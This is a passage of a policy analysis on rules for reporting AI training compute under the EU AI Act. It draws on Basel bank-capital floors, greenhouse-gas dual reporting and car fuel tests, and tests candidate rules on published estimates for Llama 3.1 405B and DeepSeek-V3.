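Banks have to fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Riskier assets require more capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, lets them use their own models to measure some risks if their supervisors approve. A bank whose model gives a lower estimate of risk needs less capital.

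The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a test of how much the choice of model affects calculated risk. In June 2013, 17 banks from nine countries calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolios, so differences in the results had to come from the banks' models or their supervisors' rules.

| Portfolio | Lowest capital requirement | Highest | Ratio | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
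|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler products only | €8.6 million | €18.5 million | 2.1 | 24% |
| Simple and complex products | €6.3 million | €19.7 million | 3.1 | 26% |

A single unusual bank can determine the ratio, so the standard deviation is a better guide to typical differences. Most of the variation came from the models, not from the multipliers that supervisors set and apply to the output of some models. When the Committee set all these multipliers to the minimum of 3, the standard deviations rose slightly, to 26% and 30% of the mean.

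The Committee then recalculated one measure, value-at-risk, which estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. It standardised three modelling choices: how many years of data to use, how to scale up short-term losses, and how to calculate the cut-off for a rare loss. This reduced the variation by only about a third. The rest came from differences in the histories of gains and losses that banks had calculated for the same portfolios.

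In October 2013, the Committee proposed to fix more of the parameters and to stop banks from using their own models for certain complex credit portfolios. It also wanted more disclosure and more consistent supervision. The exercise took considerable work. Banks ran their models on up to 42 portfolios and answered questionnaires. Teams of typically five to eight members of the Committee's working group or their colleagues visited six of the banks, and a representative of the bank's own supervisor joined each team.

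The results show how far estimates can differ for the same assets, but not how much banks' actual capital was affected, because the portfolios were hypothetical and the banks took part voluntarily. The Basel Committee also did not try to decide which models were right. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), which covered loans and similar assets and drew on data from more than 100 banks, also found considerable variation in average risk.

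### Models that understated risk

Variation alone doesn't show that banks' figures are too low. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compared banks' risk estimates with what happened to their loans. Because German banks introduced the model-based approach at different times, the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules.

The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates, so if a bank expected 1% of its borrowers to default, 1.5% to 2% would. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, but Behn and colleagues found that banks assigned them significantly lower risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a loan requires.

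The reform lowered large banks' capital requirements, and they expanded lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not introduced models. Behn and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may work better when complex ones are too hard to apply well. Their evidence comes from one reform in one country, but it shows that estimates can be too low on average even when supervisors have approved the models.

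### A floor under the result

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far banks can lower their figures by using models. Each bank also calculates its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) with standard formulas that the regulator sets. The total it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard result:

reported total = the larger of (model result) and (0.725 × standard result)

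A bank's models can lower its total by at most 27.5% from the figure the standard formulas give. If the formulas give €100 billion, a bank whose models give €60 billion has to use €72.5 billion, while a bank whose models give €80 billion can use that figure.

The floor rules out only the lowest estimates, and it applies to the bank's total instead of each portfolio. Suppose the standard formulas give €50 billion for each of two portfolios, while the bank's models give €25 billion for the first and €50 billion for the second. The models' total is €75 billion, so the floor has no effect, even though the first portfolio's estimate is half the standard figure.

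A floor also needs a basis that the bank can't influence much. In 2013, the Basel Committee had a floor for the complex credit portfolios, but banks calculated it partly from their own estimates of default and loss. The measure behind this floor varied more between banks than any of the model results the floor was meant to limit. A floor for compute would have the same weakness if it relied on the developer's own assumption about utilisation.

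The output floor adds compliance work because banks with approved models have to run a second calculation for the same assets. Some may need extra capital even when their low estimates are correct. National rules also vary. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, includes the floor in its comparison of how the EU, the UK and the US have put the Basel standards into law, and calls their implementation fragmented.

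### Two figures for the same electricity

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have to include those from generating the electricity they buy. The GHG Protocol, which publishes the most widely used standards for such reports, has required two figures for these emissions since 2015. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based figure depends on the electricity contracts the company has signed. Companies need the market-based figure only where information about such contracts exists.

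For example, suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. It buys certificates for 90,000 MWh of solar power. For the remaining 10,000 MWh, it uses a rate of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, which leaves out clean electricity that other customers have claimed.

location-based: 100,000 × 0.4 = 40,000 tonnes
market-based: 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 tonnes

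Dual reporting prevents the company from reporting only the 5,000 tonnes, but it doesn't limit the choices within each method. Under the current guidance, the company has to match certificates to its consumption "as close as possible" in time, but annual matching is acceptable. So it can count solar power generated at noon towards the electricity it uses at night.

The proposed revision would require large organisations to match their contracts to their consumption hour by hour. The clean electricity would also have to come from a place that could plausibly supply the company. If only 50,000 MWh of the company's solar power met the hourly requirement, its market-based figure would rise from 5,000 to 25,000 tonnes.

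A public consultation on these changes ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so many answers came from organisations that would have to do the work or pay for it.

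Critics argued that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean electricity at all, and pointed to missing data and the costs of implementation and audits. Supporters replied that hourly matching was already happening in a growing number of markets and would direct money towards new clean power. The summary gives no cost figures, so readers can't weigh the cost against the gain in accuracy.

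The GHG Protocol tried to keep costs down by exempting most organisations from hourly matching, allowing standard consumption profiles where hourly data is missing, and protecting existing contracts. Some respondents thought these exceptions would weaken the rule, while others found it too demanding even with them.

Companies using the location-based method can also choose how detailed their figures for the grid's emissions are. The GHG Protocol proposed that they use the most precise figures that are free, public and from a credible source. Respondents noted that some companies would still buy more detailed ones, while others wouldn't have the consumption data to use them.

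In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, so companies could end up with more methods. Trellis, a trade publication, reports that a consultation draft of a wider, unified framework is due in the second quarter of 2027.

Dual reporting works for emissions partly because readers can use both figures. A legal threshold requires a single figure, so a regulator that received one compute estimate above the threshold and one below it would still need a rule for which one counts.

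### Car fuel tests

Until 2017, European carmakers measured official fuel consumption and CO2 emissions with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The rules let them use tyres with low rolling resistance, leave out optional equipment that added weight, and start the test with a fully charged battery. They could also declare a CO2 figure below the measured one, as long as the measurement exceeded it by no more than 4%. A car measured at 125 grams per kilometre could therefore have an official figure of 120.2. The margin worked like the Commission's 30% margin for compute, but was much smaller.

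The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records. It estimated that new cars emitted more CO2 on the road than in the test, by about 8% in 2001 and about 39% in 2017. The lawful flexibilities explain only part of that gap, because the test also involved unusually gentle driving and left the air conditioning off.

The EU began to introduce a new test in September 2017. Its driving cycle is longer and faster, the result includes a correction for the battery's charge, and the official figure reflects the weight and equipment of the individual car. Carmakers had to retest their models, and in 2018 some, including Volkswagen, couldn't sell some cars until the tests were complete.

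The new test didn't remove the incentive to choose a convenient figure. The EU planned to base future CO2 targets on carmakers' early results under the new test, so a high starting figure would make later targets easier to meet. In 2018, the Commission found that carmakers were declaring figures above their own measurements, and legislators then based the starting point on measured values. Fuel consumption readings from petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 were still about a fifth higher than the official figures.

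### Where the comparison with compute fails

Thousands of organisations report their electricity emissions, but only a few companies train models near 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office therefore can't expect to notice an unusual estimate by comparing it with hundreds of similar ones. Even 17 banks were too few for the Basel Committee to rank the causes of variation reliably. But with so few developers, a regulator could examine each calculation.

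A bank's capital requirement rises with its estimated risk, so every bank that uses models gains from a lower estimate. AI developers gain from a lower compute estimate only if they are close to a threshold. For those developers, a 2% difference can determine whether the estimate reaches the threshold, while accountants would often treat a 2% difference in profit as too small to matter.

Restating compute also has different consequences from restating profit. When a shop restates last year's profit, readers can compare it with this year's. A developer that restated an older model's compute from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would be admitting that it had released a model above the EU's higher threshold without notifying the Commission. A duty to restate could therefore discourage developers from adopting a more accurate method.

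Errors in compute figures are also less likely to be discovered. The shop's low profit in the first year leads to a higher one in the second, but operations left out of one model's total aren't added to the next model's. Behn and colleagues could check banks' estimates against later defaults, and drivers can compare official fuel consumption with the fuel they buy. Nothing that happens after a model's release shows that its training compute was higher than reported, so a regulator would need the developer's records to check.

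The Basel Committee considers some variety in risk models desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks used the same model. Having developers count training compute differently offers no comparable benefit, because once training is complete, the figure describes work that the chips have already done.

Training techniques also change faster than the practices these rules cover. Companies still use the two inventory formulas in the standard that the IASB revised in 2003. The GHG Protocol has been under revision since 2022, and in that time developers have started using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models. Under IAS 8, a company may adopt a new policy for transactions that differ in substance from earlier ones, and this doesn't count as a change in policy. A developer that alters its training process with every model could often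 claim such a difference, so a consistency rule would rarely restrict it.

Accounting rules also depend on people who can judge what counts as "reliable" or "more relevant". Independent auditors make these judgments for many companies and can draw on decades of earlier cases. In banking, supervisors approve models before banks may use them for capital requirements. Compute estimation has no established audit profession and few precedents, so a regulator would find it easier to enforce a fixed formula than a requirement to choose the most informative method.

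## Consistency rules for compute estimates, tested on published models

A regulator could limit the effect of the choice of method by prescribing a formula, requiring two estimates or defining the inputs more tightly. For Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, tighter input definitions would reduce the discretionary band from 1.67 to 1.1 or less, and developers could still choose their method. Averaging two estimates would reduce it only to about 1.3. None of these rules specifies which operations belong to a model, so a regulator would also need an itemised list of what each developer left out.

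### Seven candidate rules

- One prescribed method: every developer uses the same formula, for example 6ND with active parameters.
- Dual reporting with an average: the developer calculates a hardware-based estimate H and an architecture-based estimate A, and compares their geometric mean, √(H × A), with the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose this rule.
- Higher of two: the developer calculates H and A and compares the larger one with the threshold.
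- One-sided margin: the reported figure may be higher than the true total, but not lower.
- Fixed definitions: the developer may use any method, but active parameters, processed tokens and utilisation each have only one meaning.
- Same method over time: the developer uses one method for all its models. If it changes the method, it recalculates the figures for earlier models.
- Automatic counters: the chips or the training software count the operations, and the developer reports the count.

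The next table applies the rules to the earlier estimates for the two models. It leaves out estimates that the European Commission's guidelines forbid but includes those whose status is unclear.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B, in 10^25 FLOP | Band | DeepSeek-V3, in 10^24 FLOP | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 3.3 to 5.5 | 1.67 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 1.67 |
| 6ND prescribed | 3.8 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of two | 3.5 to 4.7 | 1.34 | 3.1 to 4.0 | 1.29 |
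| Higher of two | 3.8 to 5.5 | 1.45 | 3.3 to 5.0 | 1.51 |
| One-sided margin | 4.1 to 5.5 | 1.35 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 1.43 |
| Fixed definitions | 3.8 to 4.2 | 1.10 | 3.3 to 3.4 | 1.05 |
| Fixed definitions and higher of two | 4.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Same method over time | 3.3 to 5.5 | 1.67 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 1.67 |
| Automatic counters | No published counts | – | No published counts | – |

For a developer near a threshold, the low end of the range matters more than its width. Suppose a developer's estimates are spread like those for Llama 3.1 405B, but close to 10^25 FLOP. Without a new rule, the largest accurate total it could report as 10^25 is 1.23 × 10^25. The geometric mean lowers that maximum to 1.15 × 10^25, and the higher-of-two rule lowers it to 1.07 × 10^25. A one-sided margin removes the gap between the accurate and reported totals. The higher-of-two rule therefore prevents more low reports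 than averaging does, even though it leaves a wider range.

### Fixed definitions

A regulator could define the three inputs as follows:

- Active parameters are the average number of parameters by which the chips multiply a token's numbers in the forward pass. They include attention, shared experts, routers and the output layer, but not the input embedding.
- Processed tokens are all the tokens that go through the model in training, including prompts and repeated passes. The developer counts tokens that the model only generates separately, at two operations per parameter.
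- Measured utilisation is the number of operations the chips performed in all logged hours, divided by the number they could have performed at the dense peak for the number formats used.

For both models, these definitions exclude the estimates that assume 30% or 50% utilisation, which caused most of the band. The remaining 10% gap for Llama 3.1 405B arises mainly because 6ND leaves out attention. If the regulator also required developers to count attention whenever it adds more than 5%, the Frontier Model Forum's limit for approximations, the range would be 4.06 to 4.2 × 10^25, a band of 1.03.

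These results probably overstate somewhat how closely the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates agree. The hardware-based estimates in the table rely on published MFU for Llama 3.1 405B and on a speed calculated from 6ND for DeepSeek-V3, so neither is independent of the architecture-based estimate. The gap could be larger with counter readings from the same runs.

### One prescribed formula

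Prescribing a formula removes the choice of method, but every developer's estimate is then subject to that formula's errors. Plain 6ND gives a figure about 7% too low for Llama 3.1 405B, and several times too low for a narrow model trained mainly on very long texts. A developer could then stay below a threshold by choosing a design whose compute the formula undercounts.

Prescribing the hardware-based method isn't enough if developers can still assume a utilisation rate, because the band for both models stays at 1.67. The method also fails when part of the work runs on chips the developer can't observe, for example when it buys synthetic data from another company.

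Erben and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule, under which developers use 6ND for each phase of training and switch to a detailed count if the result differs significantly from the hardware-based estimate. They don't say how large the difference has to be. Unless a regulator sets a threshold, developers could decide for themselves when the simpler formula is good enough.

Casper and colleagues consider the Frontier Model Forum's preference for context-dependent methods a loophole. Each position is reasonable for part of the problem. New model designs need new formulas, but a developer that has measured 38% utilisation doesn't need the freedom to choose between 30% and 50%.

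### Averaging two estimates or taking the higher one

If a developer lowers its hardware-based estimate by a factor of k and leaves the other one alone, the geometric mean falls by the square root of k:

√((H / k) × A) = √(H × A) / √k

Suppose A is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and H, assuming 50% utilisation, is 1.1 × 10^25. Their geometric mean is 1.15 × 10^25. If the developer assumes 37% utilisation instead, H falls by a factor of 1.35 to 8.1 × 10^24. The geometric mean falls by a factor of only 1.16, to 9.9 × 10^24, but it is now just below the threshold.

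The higher of the two estimates is 1.2 × 10^25 both before and after the change. Under this rule, lowering the lower estimate has no effect on the result. If the developer lowers the higher estimate, the result falls only until it reaches the other one.

Erben and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it treats the two methods equally. In their sample of 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the geometric mean of two estimates that far apart differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18. But their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is never higher than the geometric mean. In the example with 37% utilisation, the harmonic mean would give 9.7 × 10^24. A regulator adopting the proposal would first have to decide which mean to use, or it would add another choice of method.

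An average is hard to interpret when the estimates cover different operations. If the Commission's Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, its two estimates differ almost tenfold, with a geometric mean of 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and a harmonic mean of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither mean corresponds to a particular set of operations, and the sensible response to such a gap is to find out which operations the chips performed.

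Taking the higher estimate can overstate compute. If A is an accurate 8.0 × 10^24 but the developer calculates H as 1.3 × 10^25 from an assumed utilisation, the rule puts the model above the threshold. The developer can correct this by measuring its utilisation, so the rule gives developers a reason to keep good records. Under the current guidelines, by contrast, a developer with poor records can defend a wider range of assumptions.

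### Why two estimates may be only one

Both dual-reporting rules fail if the developer uses MFU as the utilisation, because H then always equals A. If omitting attention lowers A by a factor of 1.2, H falls by the same factor, and so do the average and the higher of the two. Under either rule, the developer would report a run of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two matching estimates would seem to confirm that figure.

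Erben and colleagues explain utilisation in terms of MFU, so a developer could follow their proposal and still produce only one independent estimate. They do ask for utilisation logs as well. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to calculate H from the chips' own counters and allowing MFU only as a further check.

### The 20% exemption

Erben and colleagues also propose that developers needn't track minor activities in detail if these together use less than 20% of total training compute. The developer would certify that it was under the limit without listing each activity. The regulator could still ask the developer to count a particular technique toward the threshold, which implies that the developer can otherwise leave that technique out.

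By leaving out just under 20% of its compute under the exemption, a developer could bring a total of almost 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP down to the threshold. The Commission measures its 30% margin from the reported figure, so the true total can be up to 1.3 times that figure. With both allowances, the true total could reach 1.3 × 1.25 × 10^25, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the architecture-based estimate leaves out the minor activities but the hardware-based one includes them, the geometric mean falls by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12.

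For DeepSeek-V3, the exemption would cover the stages after pre-training, which took about 4% of the reported chip hours. It would matter more for the dense model in the earlier example, whose total was 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP without recomputation. Generating private synthetic data took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP of that, or 19%. If a regulator added the exemption to the Commission's rules, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate this data without publishing the data, and report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

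Erben and colleagues arrived at 20% by rounding up the 18% difference that remained after averaging. They reason that an activity smaller than the measurement error isn't worth tracking. But measurement errors can raise or lower an estimate, whereas the exemption can only lower it. A developer also has to estimate its minor activities to know that they are below 20%, so it could add that rough estimate to the total.

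### A one-sided margin

Under the Commission's current margin, two reports for the same known total can differ by a factor of up to 1.86. A one-sided margin would prevent underreporting by requiring the reported figure R to be at least the true total T and at most T / 0.7. Reports could then differ by a factor of up to 1.43. For Llama 3.1 405B, this rule would exclude even the 6ND figure, so Meta would have to add attention compute or round up.

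A developer that doesn't know the exact total would have to report the top of its range. If it thinks the total is between 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, it would report 1.4 × 10^25.

The regulator could achieve much the same by leaving the reported figure unchanged and comparing its upper limit with the threshold. A developer that measures 9.4 × 10^24 with 5% uncertainty has an upper limit of 9.9 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold, while one that estimates the same figure with 30% uncertainty has an upper limit of 1.2 × 10^25 and would have to notify. This rule would cover some models that are actually below the threshold, especially when compute is estimated before training. Developers could withdraw the notification once they had logs of the finished run, if the law allowed it.

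### The same method over time

A rule to keep the same method doesn't narrow the range of estimates for one model, because the developer can choose the method with the lowest result at the start. But it makes comparisons between models much more reliable. If Meta and DeepSeek could each choose any estimate in the starting range, Llama 3.1 405B could appear to have used between 6.6 and 18.4 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The ratio is 11.5 if both use 6ND, and 11.1 if both use chip hours with the same assumed utilisation.

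Requiring a developer to restate its earlier estimates when it changes methods, as in accounting, can discourage it from switching when a new model gets close to a threshold. Suppose the architecture-based estimate for its first model is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.04 × 10^25, and it reports the lower figure. For its second model, the estimates are 1.06 × 10^25 and 9.7 × 10^24, respectively. Switching to the hardware-based method would keep the second model below the threshold, but the developer would have to restate the first model's compute as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

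If both estimates for the first model had been far below the threshold, the developer could have switched methods without consequence. A consistency rule also doesn't affect a company with only one model near the threshold, though the choice of method can matter most for such a company.

### Automatic operation counters

Developers could also automate the count. Erben and colleagues mention software profilers, which make a detailed count less work by calculating operations from the model's design. The result is still an architecture-based estimate, whereas counters on the chip record the operations the hardware performed.

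*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to count operations on a chip. The cheapest is to adapt the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have. A second design spreads thousands of small security circuits over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In the third design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip.

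Existing counters are the weakest of these against cheating, because developers can access them through the chip's firmware (its built-in control software). This weakness matters less when a developer reports honestly but chooses a convenient method. Ansari considers existing counters suitable for domestic regulation in the near term, when companies cooperate.

Secure counters would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in verification would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in developing the most advanced models. The proposed system would let a developer prove how much compute it used without revealing details of the model. Adding the hardware to existing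 chips would be faster, but the hardware would be easier to circumvent.

Even an exact count would include everything the chips did, so the total would depend on what the developer leaves out. For the dense model in the earlier example, a developer could use the same perfect log to report totals from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP.

To narrow this range, the Commission has to change the rules on scope. If it required providers to leave out recomputation, instead of making its inclusion optional, the range in this example would shrink from 1.57 to 1.24. Ending the exemption for public synthetic data that the provider generated itself would reduce the range to 1.

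### The seven principles and an itemised report

Casper and colleagues address scope more directly. They propose seven principles for counting both the compute and the money that developers use:

1. Count everything the developer uses on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the cost and compute behind open resources that already existed.
3. Leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
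4. Allow reasonable estimates when exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger duties.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

The exemption for reducing risks is meant to avoid discouraging safety work, such as filtering images of child sexual abuse out of the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Developers would have to show that the activity didn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves capabilities too and the two are hard to separate. Their argument is stronger for training than for tests that leave the model unchanged.

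A separate cost threshold would make the choice of compute method less important, because changing the formula doesn't change what the developer spent. It would also help when a developer buys data from another company's model, since the developer knows the price but not the compute. But a cost threshold would need its own rules, such as whether to count salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, and expect the price of compute to fall by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, a fixed cost threshold would allow more compute each year.

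The itemised report would do the most to expose a convenient choice of method. For each activity, it would give the purpose, an explanation of any exemption or estimate, the calculation and the result. The next table adapts the idea to the dense model from the earlier example, with some further operations in the chip logs. It starts from each of the two estimates and accounts for the difference between them.

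| Item | FLOP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All operations on the project's chips | 1.42 × 10^25 | Counters and a record of number formats |
| Minus recomputation | −2.8 × 10^24 | Training software settings |
| Minus purely diagnostic tests | −2 × 10^23 | Job logs |
| Minus discarded experiments | −6 × 10^23 | Job logs and a reason for each exclusion |
| Hardware-based total | 1.06 × 10^25 | |
| Pre-training by 6ND | 7.8 × 10^24 | Parameter and token counts |
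| Attention | 6 × 10^23 | Sequence lengths |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^24 | All tokens generated, including discarded ones |
| Architecture-based total | 1.04 × 10^25 | |
| Unexplained difference | 2 × 10^23 | Possibly padding or steps repeated after failures |

A regulator could use this table to recalculate the total under a different rule. The total would be close to 1.42 × 10^25 under Casper and colleagues' principles, which count recomputation and discarded experiments. If the developer published its synthetic data, the architecture-based total would fall to 8.4 × 10^24, and the table would show that only the exemption kept the model below the threshold.

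The report would also have to cover models slightly below the threshold, or the regulator wouldn't see the cases that matter most. One option is to require the report whenever the total before exclusions is above the threshold.

### What outsiders can check

Regulators can compare a developer's figure with outside evidence, but most of this evidence is too coarse to detect a convenient choice of method. Cloud companies already record chip types, chip hours and power use for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, although they don't cover developers' own data centres or combine data from several cloud companies.

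Chip hours alone give an upper limit on training compute. To get an estimate, the regulator has to assume a utilisation rate. Erben and colleagues consider 20% to 60% typical, so the highest estimate is three times the lowest.

| Evidence | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hours at the full 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip hours at 20% to 60% of that peak | 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 to 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
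| Size of the cluster | 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| Approximate power | 16 MW | 2 MW |

This evidence would be enough to place Llama 3.1 405B above 10^25 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, the upper limit at the 16-bit peak is just below the threshold, but at the 8-bit peak it would be twice as high. A regulator would therefore need to know the number formats or a measured speed to be sure that DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold.

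Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate based on the energy used in training, which providers must also document. A regulator can convert this energy into chip hours, but the same uncertainty about utilisation remains. A regulator with only a meter reading for the whole building also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

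Satellite images are even less precise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that they reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million H100-hours, which requires about 3,250 chips and a little over 3 MW if spread over 90 days. An image might therefore miss the data centre, and even if it didn't, it couldn't show how the developer counted the compute.

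Erben and colleagues also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could flag a small model with a much larger teacher, but better data or algorithms could also explain such performance. The check is unlikely to reveal a difference of a factor of 1.7 between two methods.

About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' records. They suggest that developers could request these records and submit them voluntarily. A developer that uses several cloud companies for training would have to collect records from all of them.

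### Costs and objections

Stricter rules would create more work. Erben and colleagues say that companies may currently estimate compute less formally than a regulator would require. They also point out that hardware fails about every half hour on a cluster of 100,000 chips, so submitting a log for every chip would be impractical. Averages over a whole phase of training would be enough for most of the rules above. A regulator could also exempt any developer whose total is below the threshold even at full utilisation, which would spare most small companies the detailed work.

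Trade secrets are a harder problem. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based reporting partly because it protects trade secrets, but their dual-reporting rule would give up that protection. Casper and colleagues also warn that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates security risks. An auditor could check the full reconciliation at the developer's offices and send the regulator only the totals and exclusions.

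Hardware totals can't separate activities that share the same chips. Erben and colleagues say that if the rules exclude some activities, developers may have to run them on separate chips, which could slow communication within the cluster. They therefore recommend that regulators avoid excluding particular techniques. But if everything counts, a developer that recomputes all its activations to save memory would report a third more compute than one that trains an identical model without recomputing them.

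A more basic objection is that a precise figure can make compute seem a better measure of capability than it is. Erben and colleagues describe a late stage in training Tülu 405B that took about 0.001% as much compute as the original model's training but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Reducing the discretionary band from 1.67 to 1.1 would make two companies with the same training run more likely to have the same legal duties. That is worth having, but it is a smaller benefit than making the threshold better at identifying dangerous models, which the reduction wouldn't do.

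### Standards work in late 2026

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard *Model Documentation Form*, on which companies that sign the code document their models. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only after the Office requests them, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose. The form makes records more uniform, but it doesn't by itself alert anyone to an unusual estimate.

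The AI Act also lets the Commission prescribe a method more directly, through a delegated act, which is a binding rule the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it. Under Article 53(5), a delegated act could specify how to measure and calculate compute so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies agreed to report computational resources in line with any such act. Fixed definitions in a delegated act would have more legal force than the same definitions in the guidelines.

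European standards bodies could also settle some of these questions. Under Article 53, companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. If they follow such a standard, the law presumes that they meet the duties it covers. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include a section on review and updates, so the Commission could change the 30% margin or the list of exclusions without amending the Act.

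California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation on SB 53's definitions by 2027, and in doing so it has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. This requirement favours a definition based on chip logs over one based on a developer's private token count. A recommendation would not itself change the law.
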